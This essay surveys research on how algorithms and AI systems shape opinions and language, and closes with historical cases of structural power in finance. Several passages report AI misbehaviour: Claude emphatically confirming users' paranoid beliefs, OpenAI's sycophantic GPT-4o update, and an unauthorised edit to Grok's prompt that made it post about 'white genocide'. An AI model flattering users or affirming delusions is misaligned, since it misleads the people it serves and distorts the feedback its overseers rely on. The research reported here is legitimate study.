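
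These results are weak evidence that feeds do not affect political attitudes. The researchers measured attitudes after about six weeks of treatment on average, when slow effects would barely have begun to show. Affective polarisation in the United States rose by about 1.1 standard deviations over four decades, or about 0.003 every six weeks. Even if feeds had caused all of that growth, and removing them reversed it at the same speed, an experiment able to detect a change of 0.03 standard deviations would need to be ten times more sensitive to find the effect. Better reasons to doubt that feeds were the main cause are that polarisation had been growing for about 20 years before social media existed, and that other countries show no consistent rise.

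### Switching a feed on at X

Researchers who switch off a feed's algorithm may also learn little about what happened when people first switched it on. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested both changes in summer 2023. They paid American users of X to keep one feed setting for seven weeks. A random half used a feed selected and ordered by X's algorithm, and the rest used a chronological feed of accounts they followed. Before the experiment, 76% had used the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one, so the researchers switched the algorithm on for some people and off for others. In all, 4,965 people completed the final survey.

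The table gives the changes in percentage points with 95% confidence intervals. The intervals for switching off are approximations calculated from the published p-values.

| Opinion | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Gives priority to issues that matter to Republicans | +4.7 (0.7 to 8.7) | +0.9 (−1.2 to 3.1) |
| Finds the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 (0.8 to 10.2) | −1.0 (−3.6 to 1.6) |
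| Has no positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 (1.8 to 13.0) | −0.8 (−3.9 to 2.3) |

When the researchers combined all the questions about policy and current news, switching the algorithm on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, with an interval of 0.04 to 0.21. The estimated effect of switching it off was 0.02 in the same direction, with an interval of about −0.03 to 0.06. This interval excludes a shift of 0.12 in the opposite direction, which would be expected if the two changes had equal and opposite effects.

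Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference to the accounts that people follow. Users who switched the algorithm on began to follow more conservative activists. By the end, the share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher (interval 2.6 to 15.5) in their chronological feeds than in the feeds of people who had never switched. People who turn the algorithm off still follow the accounts they found through it, so it continues to affect what they see.

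This explanation is plausible but not certain, because the researchers did not randomly assign which feed people used before the experiment. People who had chosen the chronological feed were somewhat older, more educated and more interested in hard news. Adjusting for such differences did not change the results, but these users might also have cared more about being in control, which the researchers did not measure. A future experiment could settle the matter by switching the algorithm on for a random group and later switching it off for a random half of that group.

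The findings from X and Meta are mostly compatible. Switching off a feed had no detectable political effect on any of the platforms, and the X experiment found no effect on affective polarisation in either direction. It did find effects on opinions about topical questions, which may be easier to move than party loyalties. The X feeds were also more political, with politics making up about half of their posts, compared with about 7% of what the median Facebook user saw in 2020. Facebook had also cut the spread of partisan posts shortly before Meta's experiments began.

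Gauthier and colleagues also point to experiments in which people left Facebook, and so lost the accounts they followed as well as the algorithm. In a 2018 experiment, researchers paid people to stop using Facebook for a month and reported a fall of 0.16 standard deviations in an index of political polarisation. But about half of that fall came from a question about how often people had seen news that helped them understand one party or the other, and affective polarisation did not change significantly. The evidence for an effect on well-being is a little stronger. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* pools several such experiments and reports an average gain in well-being of 0.05 standard deviations from leaving.

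The X experiment is valuable because it tested the company's own algorithm rather than a version that researchers had slanted. Posts in the algorithmic feed had almost five times as many likes on average as posts in the chronological feed. Conservative posts were about 20% more likely to appear in the algorithmic feed, while liberal posts were only 3% more likely. But the experiment cannot show whether anyone at X wanted this tilt, because an algorithm that selects engaging posts could produce it by accident and an owner could produce the same tilt on purpose. An earlier study found that the algorithm already favoured right-wing content in 2016, years before Elon Musk bought the company.

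### Feeds that researchers designed

If a default feed has unwanted effects, its operator may be able to reduce them. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to change the feeds of 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X from September 2024 to February 2025. They randomly assigned each person to the platforms' usual ranking or to one of five alternatives. One promoted compassionate and well-reasoned posts and demoted insults and outrage. Another added news from sources across the political spectrum.

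Taken together, the five alternatives reduced affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations, which was significant at the 5% level. On a 100-point scale, the gap between people's warmth towards the two parties narrowed by 1.5 points, about the amount it had been growing every two and a half years. An earlier experiment on X by Piccardi and colleagues, which moved polarising posts lower in people's feeds for ten days, found a reduction of 2.1 points.

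The researchers tested ten main outcomes and found significant effects on three. If none of the effects were real and the outcomes were independent, three or more would pass a 5% threshold only about 1% of the time, so the experiment probably detected a real effect, although any single result could still be due to chance. One of the three effects was that people reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. Another was a change in time spent, which fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit but rose by 0.32 on X.

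The rise on X matters for who is responsible. On this evidence, X could make its feed slightly less polarising and also gain a little attention, which weakens the defence that any alternative to a polarising feed would lose users' attention. If X's managers know this and keep the old ranking, they have at least accepted the extra polarisation as a by-product.

Stray and colleagues could only change feeds in desktop browsers, though people mostly read social media on their phones. They expect a platform adopting such a ranking would reduce polarisation by more than they measured. Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, the analysis covers only those who kept it for at least a week and answered a survey. Those who left and those who stayed were similar on the characteristics the researchers compared.

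### Writing assistants that take a side

A writing assistant can influence people through sentences that they adopt as their own. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users’ Views* (Jakesch et al., 2023), people wrote about social media with help from a language model that favoured one side. The model's opinion considerably affected both what they wrote and the views they reported in a survey. Most participants did not notice that the assistant was biased, according to AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023). Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, said that writing with the assistant "doesn't really feel like I'm being persuaded". People felt that they were expressing their own thoughts with some help. The team found the same kind of shift on a second topic but had not yet established how long it lasted.

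The same group has since run two more experiments, with 2,582 participants in total. In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (2026), participants wrote short essays, some with an assistant that suggested biased ways to complete their sentences. The topics included standardised testing, the death penalty and whether felons should vote, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. A survey after the task showed that the attitudes of people who had used the assistant had moved towards its position. The researchers had registered their plans in advance, which makes it less likely that they picked a favourable result afterwards.

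Naaman told Science News that to flip an election "you only need 20,000 people in Pennsylvania". A small shift across millions of users could easily move that many, but someone who becomes a little more sympathetic to standardised tests after writing an essay has not changed their vote, and may have returned to their old view by polling day. The researchers also slanted their assistants on purpose. Their experiments show that a company could shift opinion in this way, either deliberately or by accident if its model happened to favour one side of an issue. They do not show how far the popular assistants lean, or on which issues.

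Warnings can fail in more than one way. If readers are told only that a text may come from AI, they might become suspicious of all of it, including the accurate parts. *Evaluating Human Sensitivity to Gender Biased AI-Generated Content* (2026) uses a design that could reveal this, testing whether people respond differently once they hear that a statement may come from AI. Participants respond to 40 statements at a time, half of them biased claims about men and women from Google's autocomplete and half of them neutral statements that people wrote. A useful label would lower agreement with the biased statements without changing agreement with the neutral ones. Even if a warning named the direction of an assistant's bias, writers would still have to guess how far their own opinion had already moved.

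### Whether assistance makes people more alike

People's attitudes can move towards an assistant's position without becoming more alike. If everyone moves five points in the same direction, the average changes but the differences between people stay the same. If everyone moves a tenth of the way towards the assistant's position, the differences shrink by a tenth. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to compare the spread of people's answers as well as the averages.

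The evidence on wording is more direct. Experiments by Arnold and colleagues in 2020 and by Buschek and colleagues in 2021 found that people write more predictable language with AI assistance. If one model leads many writers to use the phrases to which it assigns the highest probability, their texts will probably share more phrases, although predictable sentences need not all resemble one another.

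Competition between assistants might do little to keep opinions diverse. In a simple hypothetical case, opinions on a 100-point scale have an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 20, and each user moves a tenth of the way towards their assistant's position. If everyone uses an assistant that favours 70, the average rises to 52 and the standard deviation falls to 18. If a random half of them use a rival that favours 30 instead, the average stays at 50 but the standard deviation still falls to 18.1, so opinions end up almost as similar as they would with a single assistant.

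The outcome also depends on which assistant each person uses. If opinions follow a bell curve, and everyone above 50 chooses the assistant that favours 70 while everyone else chooses the other, the standard deviation only falls to about 19.6, because each assistant keeps its users' opinions away from the middle. If every assistant on the market favoured 70, perhaps because their developers had trained them on similar text, switching between them would not prevent the shift.

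### What experiments on individuals miss

Nearly all of these experiments change a system for some people and leave it alone for others. This works well when each person responds only to their own screen, but people also respond to one another. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that the effect of an item's position on clicks gives a reliable lower bound on performative power only if the people or searches in the experiment do not affect each other. They add that researchers would have to change the system for the whole population at once to show that a platform's power is large.

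During the 2010 US congressional elections, researchers randomised messages encouraging people to vote among 61 million Facebook users. *Social influence and political mobilization*, a later paper by the same team, reports that the message directly led about 60,000 more people to vote, or roughly one in a thousand of those users. By comparing the friends of people who did and did not receive it, the researchers estimated that it indirectly led another 280,000 to vote. Most of the effect therefore spread from person to person, and only between close friends who probably also knew each other offline.

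An ordinary comparison between treated and untreated users would have missed those 280,000. Suppose everyone has 100 friends, and a feed change leads each user to share one more friendly post a month if their own feed changes, plus 0.02 more for each friend whose feed changes. If researchers change 1% of feeds at random, people in both groups have on average one friend with a changed feed. Both groups share the extra 0.02, so it cancels out and the researchers measure an effect of 1. But if the platform changed every feed, each person would share 1 + 100 × 0.02 = 3 more posts, three times the measured effect.

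Some effects begin only when a change reaches nearly everyone. Politicians and video makers have no reason to adapt to a ranking that a few thousand volunteers see, but they would soon notice if a platform used it for their whole audience. Stray and colleagues think such adaptation could matter even more than users' influence on one another, and expect both effects to add to the benefits of their rankings.

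Effects can also shrink when everyone has the same system. If an assistant writes excellent cover letters, the first applicant to use it may be more likely to get an interview. Once all the applicants use it, their letters are equally good and the employer has to choose on other grounds. An experimenter who gave the assistant to a random tenth of applicants would find a real benefit to them and could wrongly conclude that it would help everyone.

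Researchers can capture some of this by randomising whole schools, towns or groups of friends, so that most of the people who influence one another get the same version. That takes many separate groups, and few outside researchers could persuade a whole town to install a browser extension. A platform's operator could do it much more easily, by changing the system in some towns and not others, but it would also decide what to test and whether to publish the results.

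## Observations of systems in everyday use

Researchers who cannot change a system can only observe people using it. They lack experimental control, but they see the product people really use, sometimes over years. However, companies do not decide at random what each person sees. A search company puts a link at the top because it expects people to click on it, so that link would probably get more clicks than its neighbours even if position made no difference. And once a chatbot has hundreds of millions of users, it is hard to find a comparable group it has not reached.

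### Near ties in search advertising

Advertisers bid for the slots at the top of a page of search results. A popular shop may outbid its rivals and also attract more clicks wherever its advertisement appears, so the average number of clicks in each slot does not show how much the slot itself matters. Randomising the shop's own bids would not solve the problem, because rivals might bid most when people are keenest to buy, which would push the shop's advertisement into the second slot at those times.

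Narayanan and Kalyanam (2015), in *Position Effects in Search Advertising and their Moderators*, used a method called regression discontinuity. The search engine ranks advertisements by a score based on the bid and a measure of quality. Suppose that a shop scores 6.01 on one search and its rival scores 6.00, and on another search the scores are reversed. The shop's score has hardly changed, but its advertisement has dropped from first to second. If people click on it less often when it narrowly loses than when it narrowly wins, position is the likely cause, because nothing else about the shop changes abruptly at the point where the scores cross.

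This works only if advertisers cannot arrange to win narrowly, which is hard to do without knowing their rivals' scores. Narayanan and Kalyanam did need to know the scores, and they had the records of four competing companies, including bids, quality scores, clicks and sales. According to Stanford's business school, competitors never see this information about one another.

In the second slot, people clicked on an advertisement 0.02326 times per impression, meaning each time it appeared. In the first slot they clicked 0.0048 times more:

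0.0048 / 0.02326 ≈ 21%

Over a million impressions, the first ad slot would get about 28,060 clicks and the second 23,260. Hardt and colleagues use this gap to set a lower bound on the search engine's performative power. They suppose the company adjusts its scores just enough to swap the top two ads on every search. If each search counts as a separate person and what one person sees does not affect what another clicks, this power is at least 0.0048.

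How much power that is depends on whether we consider the people searching or the advertisers. Fewer than one search in 200 ends differently, so the people searching would hardly notice. But an advertiser that moves up a place gains a fifth more visitors without improving its product. The search engine could have this effect without favouring anyone, since any company that won the slot would gain as much.

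The estimate applies only to near ties between advertisements. When one advertisement is far more relevant than the other, people may look for it further down the page, and its position may matter less. The estimate also comes from an older layout of Google's page, which had a second column of advertisements on the right. An advertisement that drops from first to second position loses 17% of its clicks, while ordinary results lost 44% in Mendler-Dünner and colleagues' browser experiment.

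### Chatbot words in human speech

OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public on 30 November 2022. Access did not depend on a score, so researchers cannot compare people who narrowly qualified with people who narrowly missed out. They can, however, look at words that early versions of ChatGPT greatly overused, such as "delve", "meticulous" and "showcase". If people began to use these words more in their own speech, they may have picked them up from the chatbot. This would be a clear case of unintended influence, since there is no sign that OpenAI wanted to spread these words.

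*The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to measure chatbots' influence on how people write and speak. It examined more than 30,000 papers and 1,000 talks from machine learning conferences and found that words typical of chatbots, such as "significant", had become more common in abstracts and talks. But conference speakers often read from notes, which a chatbot may have written.

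Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, looked for unscripted speech. In a later revision, they analysed 824,634 English podcast episodes from January 2017 to April 2026, about 737,000 hours of talk. They kept only episodes with real exchanges between speakers, and trained a program to recognise spontaneous speech from features such as hesitations and repetitions, which it did correctly about 90% of the time. They had also noticed that "um" suddenly became more common in YouTube's transcripts around May 2020, more likely because YouTube changed its software than because people changed how they spoke, so they transcribed every episode with the same software.

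The researchers looked for words that the chatbot uses more often than people do. They had several of OpenAI's models polish human-written texts, including scientific abstracts, emails and school essays, and scored each word by how much more often it appeared in the polished versions than in the originals. "Delve" had the highest score.

The researchers then estimated how often people would have said "delve" if ChatGPT had never existed. They combined words that the models neither favoured nor avoided into a weighted average that had followed the same trend as "delve" before ChatGPT's release. This average, called a synthetic control, stands in for a population without ChatGPT. The table shows how far the share of episodes containing "delve" departed from it.

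| Type of podcast | 13 to 18 months after release | Most recent months |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% | −15% |
| Education | +32% | −11% |
| Business | +31% | −30% |
| Sample from all categories | +9% | −35% |

The 95% confidence interval for the early rise in science and technology podcasts is 22% to 63%. The evidence is weaker elsewhere, and in sports podcasts "delve" became slightly less common. Of the 36 words with the highest scores, 28 became more common after the release, 13 of them clearly so. Two clearly became less common. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" have stayed above their expected levels.

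Yakura and colleagues tested whether these words were already coming into fashion and the chatbot had learned the fashion early. They repeated their analysis as if ChatGPT had come out in each of 28 earlier months, and found no comparable acceleration in any of them. They also ran an experiment in which 496 people picked up a chatbot's choice of synonyms, which shows that this kind of learning can happen. A change in what people talk about doesn't easily explain the rise either, because a word like "meticulous" can be used on any subject, unlike "vaccine", which spread with the pandemic, or "gpu", which spread with interest in AI.

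Some doubts remain. The study counts an episode if it contains the word even once, including when guests are mocking the word, though few people joked about "boast". The synthetic control is made of words rather than people, and ChatGPT may have affected those words too. English-speaking podcasters are also more likely than most people to have spent time with chatbots or with people who use them. The study cannot show whether a speaker learned "delve" from ChatGPT or from a colleague.

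After its earlier rise, the use of "delve" in podcasts began to fall around the middle of 2024. By then many people had learned to recognise the word as a sign of AI writing, and OpenAI had just made a newer model free to use. Later models also used the word less. Speakers may have been avoiding embarrassment, or they may have been hearing the word less often. Because both changes came at about the same time, the podcasts cannot show which mattered more. Nothing pushed speakers back towards "delve" once they dropped it, so ChatGPT had influenced their vocabulary without controlling it.

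*Model Misalignment and Language Change* (Anderson, Galpin and Juzek, 2025) is a smaller and less conclusive study. It compared 20 words associated with AI with 87 synonyms in 22.1 million words from 17 conversational podcasts. On a weighted average, the AI words became about 23% more common after 2022 and the synonyms about 3%, and the smaller increase could be chance. But six of the 20 AI words became less common, including "crucial" and "realm", and "delve" rose only from about 30 uses to about 50, too few for a firm conclusion. The study used equal numbers of episodes from before and after 2022, but the episodes differed in length. Lex Fridman's long interview show supplied about a fifth of the earlier words and nearly a third of the later ones, so part of the change could reflect the habits of one host and his guests. The paper leaves open whether AI caused the shift or the language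 was changing anyway.

Researchers can study many more languages in writing, but they can no longer be sure that a person chose the words. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (Juzek, 2026) gave a version of GPT-4.1 the first halves of up to 100,000 news sentences in each language and compared its endings with those the journalists had written. In English, "emphasize" appeared in 5,180 of the model's endings and 16 of the journalists'. Verbs with a similar meaning were among the words the model overused most in 24 of the 34 languages, including unrelated languages.

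Juzek then counted how often the 20 words that AI most overuses in each language appeared in real news. Between 2020–2021 and 2023–2024, these words became 15.1% more common on average, while comparison words became 4.5% less common. The AI words rose in 26 languages and fell in eight. This fits the idea that one company's model is shifting many languages in the same direction, but newspapers publishing chatbot text would produce the same figures even if no journalist's vocabulary had changed. Juzek also cites a study of English news that found more chatbot vocabulary but no clear evidence that writing had become more uniform.

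### What people ask Claude to decide

If chatbots changed what people believe about their families or their health, it would matter more than a few extra uses of "meticulous", which are harmless. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of such changes in 1.5 million conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025 on Claude.ai, the consumer version of Anthropic's chatbot. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, and their two co-authors worked elsewhere.

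In one account, people are "situationally disempowered" to the extent that they have false beliefs about reality, make value judgements that are not authentically theirs, or act against their own values. Suppose someone is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. A chatbot could tell them that the land is scrub when it is home to endangered species. It could pressure them into ranking jobs above nature when they would otherwise do the opposite. Or it could write a letter for them to send to the planners that does not express the sender's views.

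Researchers can rarely tell a person's real values from a transcript, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured disempowerment potential, the risk that a conversation will have one of these effects. Having this potential is not the same as causing harm. Doctors also have it by this definition, because they shape both what patients know about their health and which treatments they can get.

A small version of Claude removed plainly irrelevant conversations, such as technical work. A larger version then rated the potential for each kind of distortion in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. For beliefs, the potential is severe when Claude confirms a delusion or supplies invented information. For values and actions, it is severe when the user systematically hands over moral judgements to Claude or leaves it many decisions in different parts of life. Another program grouped summaries of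 the conversations so the researchers could study patterns without reading private chats.

Severe potential to distort beliefs was the most common severe kind, at 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. That is a small share of a very large number. If a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day and the same rate:

100,000,000 × 0.00076 = 76,000 a day

This is a count of conversations, not people, and one troubled person may have many. The researchers expect the rate to vary between chatbots because the models and their users differ.

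The figure is approximate even for Claude. On a test set, more than 95% of the program's ratings were within one level of a human's, but a moderate case rated as severe would still count as within one level. Because severe cases are rare, even a small error rate could inflate the figure. If the program had wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those mistakes would account for 0.05 of the 0.076 percentage points. The figure could also be too low, because the initial filter discarded about a tenth of the conversations it should have kept.

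The risk was concentrated in personal subjects. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe disempowerment potential, as did about 5% of those about society and culture or about health. Fewer than 1% of conversations about software development did, though they accounted for about 40% of all use.

In most of the belief cases, Claude agreed with users' claims rather than inventing its own. A user would suggest that colleagues or the police were following them, Claude would confirm it emphatically, and the user would return with a larger theory. In other conversations, people asked whether their partner was abusive, or asked for a text message to send and appeared to send it word for word.

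The researchers also looked for signs that the potential for harm had led to actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief and acted on it, for example by ending a relationship. In 0.018%, they had done something they apparently regretted, such as sending a message that Claude had drafted. The true figures may be higher, because people who regret a message don't always go back and tell the chatbot.

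But these figures do not measure Claude's effect, because nobody knows what the same people would have done without it. Without Claude, someone who believes the police are following them might have found a forum full of people who agreed, or a friend who talked them out of it. A comparison would require similar people who had the same worries but did not ask a chatbot, and Anthropic has no transcripts of their conversations.

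### Why the numbers rose, and why users approved

Sharma and colleagues also examined whether the problem was growing. Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so they used more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%.

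Anthropic released the models Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 shortly before the sharp rise, but the increase continued gradually for months, which a single release would not fully explain. People talked about risky subjects more often, but the rate also rose within those subjects. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude.

The people who gave ratings may also have changed. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 rated conversations are worrying and 500 are complaints about broken code. If a better model halves the number of complaints, the worrying share rises from 5% to 6.7% (50 out of 750), although nothing has changed for anyone with a personal problem. The researchers mention this possibility and do not claim to know the cause.

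In the same data, conversations with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation. So did those in which users had apparently adopted a false belief, presumably because these users didn't know the belief was false. Conversations in which users regretted an action were rated below average. A company that relied on these ratings would therefore notice some of the harm but see other harmful conversations rated favorably.

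Training may not reward this behaviour. Companies often train a chatbot with a preference model, a program that predicts which answers people would prefer. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering answers from Claude, generated 32 answers to each, and used a standard preference model to choose among them. The chosen answers were about as likely to be disempowering as answers picked at random, so the preference model neither worsened the problem nor corrected it. The prompts were artificial, and the program that judged the answers was sometimes inconsistent.

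Anthropic's employees had an interest in the results, although the paper does little to promote their product. Outsiders also cannot repeat the analysis, which is a larger problem. The team published its prompts and rating scales, so another company could apply them to its own chatbot, but an independent researcher would need a source of conversations. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) relies on WildChat, the largest public collection of natural chatbot conversations, with just over a million. The conversations date from April 2023 to May 1, 2024, and mostly involve GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are much older than the models people were using by 2026.

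### One change for every user

A system's influence sometimes becomes visible because the system suddenly changes, as happened by accident in April 2025 with OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o. OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not allowed for how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time. It had not announced the update because it expected the change to be subtle. The company also admitted that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this use had not been a main concern. In its later account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a release.

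Less than three weeks after OpenAI began to withdraw the update, someone deliberately changed Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI that answers questions publicly on the social network X. In a statement quoted by VentureBeat, xAI said that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025. The change required Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and Grok began to post about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI said that the change broke its rules and that whoever made it had bypassed the usual review, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025).

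If both companies are telling the truth, neither wanted what its chatbot did. No one at OpenAI was trying to make people more impulsive, but the person who edited Grok's prompt wanted it to give a particular answer. On Russell's definition, that person exercised power, at least over what Grok wrote, and xAI did not. Platformer, a technology newsletter, asked who had made the change after xAI had ignored reporters' questions for more than a day. The Decoder (2025) notes that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February. By its own account, then, xAI failed twice in about three months to stop someone from rewriting Grok's instructions, so it had less control over the chatbot than its ownership would suggest.

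Both changes spread in the same way. ChatGPT had the same default personality for all its users, and Grok used one prompt for all its users on X. The engineers who adjusted OpenAI's reward signals and the person who edited a few lines at xAI therefore didn't have to persuade users one at a time. This means an accident can affect many people, and the same channel would be valuable to a small group that wanted to use it deliberately. Mistakes can also be corrected quickly, as when Grok stopped posting about the subject within hours.

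No one knows how much either episode changed people's minds. The ChatGPT update took two days to reach everyone, and until then some people were still using the old version. If OpenAI had randomly chosen who got the update on the Thursday, it could have compared the two groups and learned something about the effect of a day's flattery. Only OpenAI could have made this comparison, and its published accounts do not mention one.

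People noticed Grok's instruction because its effects were crude and appeared in public posts. A prompt that made Grok slightly more favourable to one side of a dispute might have lasted for months. After the incident, xAI began to publish Grok's prompts so that anyone could inspect future changes. This would help to expose a similar edit, but not a change like the one OpenAI described. That flattery came mainly from training, so a published prompt need not show it.

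## Historical cases from finance and technical standards

Chatbots have been in wide use only since late 2022, so nobody can yet know how they affect a society over decades. Markets and technical standards have longer records, and theorists have argued that some of them determined outcomes without anyone in charge.

### Why governments avoid policies that would cut investment

In 1982 the political scientist Charles Lindblom published "The Market as Prison", an article about why democracies leave many attractive reforms untried. According to the summary in *Lindblom on The Market As Prison* (Farrelly, 2007), a government in a market economy cannot compel people to build factories or hire staff, so it has to induce them. If it doubled the minimum wage overnight, some employers would cut jobs and others would move abroad. The unemployment would act as an automatic punishment for the reform,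 even if each employer was only protecting its own profits and never spoke to another. Politicians who foresee this do not propose the reform, so there is usually no visible punishment. Abizadeh's Capitalist Giant, the owner whose possible departure keeps taxes low, is a simplified version of this mechanism.

Lindblom thought this created a dilemma for democracies, because no democratic state had ever arisen without a market system, yet a market also prevents democracy from developing fully. Farrelly largely agrees but treats the problem as a matter of degree, arguing that a government should push a reform through when its likely benefits outweigh the market's punishment.

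The political scientists Adam Przeworski and Michael Wallerstein examined the logic with a formal model in 1988. They concluded that once a government has suitable taxes and transfers in place, almost any division of consumption between workers and owners is compatible with continued investment. A small example illustrates how. Suppose an owner has £100 of profit, which she can spend now or invest for a year at 10%. The government takes 40% of whatever profit she spends on herself and nothing from what she invests:

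spend now: £100 × 0.6 = £60

invest, then spend: £110 × 0.6 = £66

Waiting still earns her 10%, as it would without the tax, so she has the same reason to invest. But if the government announces the tax now and brings it in next year, she can spend £100 today or £66 later, and she will probably take the money out at once. Przeworski and Wallerstein likewise found in their model that policies that do not reduce investment once they are in force can still reduce it while owners are waiting for them. A government could avoid this by acting overnight, but parties usually announce their tax plans in advance and parliaments debate them in public.

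The example also assumes that the owner cannot avoid the tax. If she could invest abroad at 10% and spend the proceeds there untaxed, she would have £110 instead of £66, and the tax would drive investment away even after it took effect. Lindblom's mechanism is therefore strongest when a reform is slow and owners can easily move capital abroad.

### Banks that refuse and banks that do nothing

The employers in Lindblom's account influence the government without setting out to, but *Structural power and bank bailouts in the United Kingdom and the United States* (Culpepper and Reinke, 2014) describes a bank that did so deliberately. The paper compares the two countries' bank rescues of 2008. In Britain, HSBC wrecked the plan that the government preferred. It was able to refuse because Britain was a fairly small part of its business. Large American banks could not defy their regulators, because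 their future income depended on the American market. Healthy banks therefore had to go along with the government's plan, and taxpayers got some of the gains when the banks recovered. Culpepper and Reinke see the American rescue as evidence against the dominance of big banks in American politics, though many people take it as proof of that dominance.

On this account, structural power depends on which side needs the other more, and the government may be the stronger side. HSBC's power was also not structural in Abizadeh's strict sense, which covers only power that works without its holder acting, because HSBC had to say no. HSBC instead had agential power, which its position made possible.

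Woll (2016) also studied the bank rescues in the United States and Europe but came to a different conclusion. Lobbying could not explain why some governments got worse terms than others. The banks benefited from being disorganised, because this left the state to pay for stabilising the economy. Woll concludes that finance has the most structural power when it "remains collectively inactive".

These findings conflict less than they seem to. HSBC deliberately chose not to take part. A government that fears a financial collapse has to step in whether the banks failed to organise on purpose or by accident, and outsiders often cannot tell which it was.

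### The British bond crisis of 2022

On Friday 23 September 2022, the British government announced a "mini-budget" of large tax cuts, which it planned to pay for by borrowing. The price of British government bonds, called gilts, fell sharply. A gilt's payments do not rise when its price falls, so a buyer who pays less gets a higher yield, and the government has to offer a similar yield when it next borrows. The yield on 30-year gilts rose by more than one percentage point in four days.

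Some investors sold because they disliked the policy, but many pension funds were forced to sell. In *Fire sales of safe assets*, Pinter, Siriwardane and Walker (2024) give the example of a pension scheme that has promised to pay £100, adjusted for inflation, in 40 years. If interest rates are 3% and inflation is 2%, the scheme needs £67.70 today to cover it. If interest rates fall to 2%, it needs the full £100. Schemes can protect themselves with long-dated gilts, which gain value when interest rates fall. Many did so through liability-driven investment (LDI) funds, which borrow to buy more gilts than the schemes' own contributions would pay for. At the start of September these funds had about £300 billion of assets, roughly half financed by debt.

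Debt made the fall in gilt prices worse by forcing funds to sell. Suppose a fund holds £100 of gilts and owes £50, so the ratio of its assets to its capital is 2. If gilts fall by 20%, the fund has £80 of gilts and still owes £50, so its capital is £30 and the ratio is 2.67. To bring the ratio back to 2, it has to sell £20 of gilts, a quarter of what it has left, and use the money to repay debt. If many funds do this at once, prices fall again and they all have to sell more. The actual ratio for LDI funds rose from 1.9 at the start of September to just under 2.4 before the mini-budget, and then to about 2.8.

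The LDI funds started selling on the day of the announcement. The Bank of England heard that day that the funds would have to sell very large amounts if conditions got worse. On Monday 26 September its governor said it was watching the markets "very closely". On Tuesday the funds sold £4.6 billion of gilts, and the Bank's staff worked through the night on a rescue. According to Wolf Street's *Bank of England explains why intervention wasn't pivot to QE* (2022), the deputy governor, Jon Cunliffe, later wrote that many funds would probably have had to start winding up the next morning. The banks that had lent to them held gilts as security and would probably have sold those as well.

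At 11 a.m. on Wednesday 28 September, the Bank announced that it would buy long-dated gilts until 14 October. The 30-year yield then fell by more than a percentage point. The relief was temporary, and the Bank later extended its purchases to inflation-linked gilts, as its staff recount in Bank Underground's *Lifting the lid on a liquidity crisis* (2023). The five largest daily moves in the 30-year inflation-linked gilt since at least 2000 came after the mini-budget, according to City AM's *Truss mini-budget sparked five worst days on UK debt market on record* (2022).

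On 3 October the government dropped its plan to abolish the top rate of income tax. On 14 October, the day the Bank's purchases ended, the prime minister, Liz Truss, dismissed her chancellor, Kwasi Kwarteng. His successor reversed almost all of the tax cuts on 17 October, and Truss announced her resignation three days later.

### How much of the fall the forced sales caused

Gilts would have lost value after the mini-budget even if no fund had been in trouble. To separate the effect of forced selling from that of the budget news, Pinter and colleagues compared gilts of similar maturity in the same hour of the same day. These gilts differed mainly in the share that LDI funds had owned at the start of September. The news should have affected them about equally, so a gap between their prices is evidence of forced selling.

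Before the mini-budget, there was no clear price gap between the gilts that LDI funds held most heavily and other gilts. By 27 September, the heavily held gilts were trading 6.87% below the others. The gap closed when the Bank of England first intervened, widened again to 7.77% by 11 October, and was gone by the end of the month. If the funds had been selling because they understood the budget better than other investors, the lower prices should have lasted.

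Pinter and colleagues use the September estimate to calculate roughly that forced sales caused at least half of the fall in long-dated gilt prices in the days after the mini-budget. If anything, this figure is probably too low, because forced sales may also have pulled down the gilts they used for comparison. A cruder method suggests a much larger effect, since within days the most heavily held third of gilts had fallen by 23.0% and the least heavily held third by 6.3%. But the heavily held gilts had longer maturities, so any rise in interest rates would have lowered their prices more.

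### Who held power during the crisis

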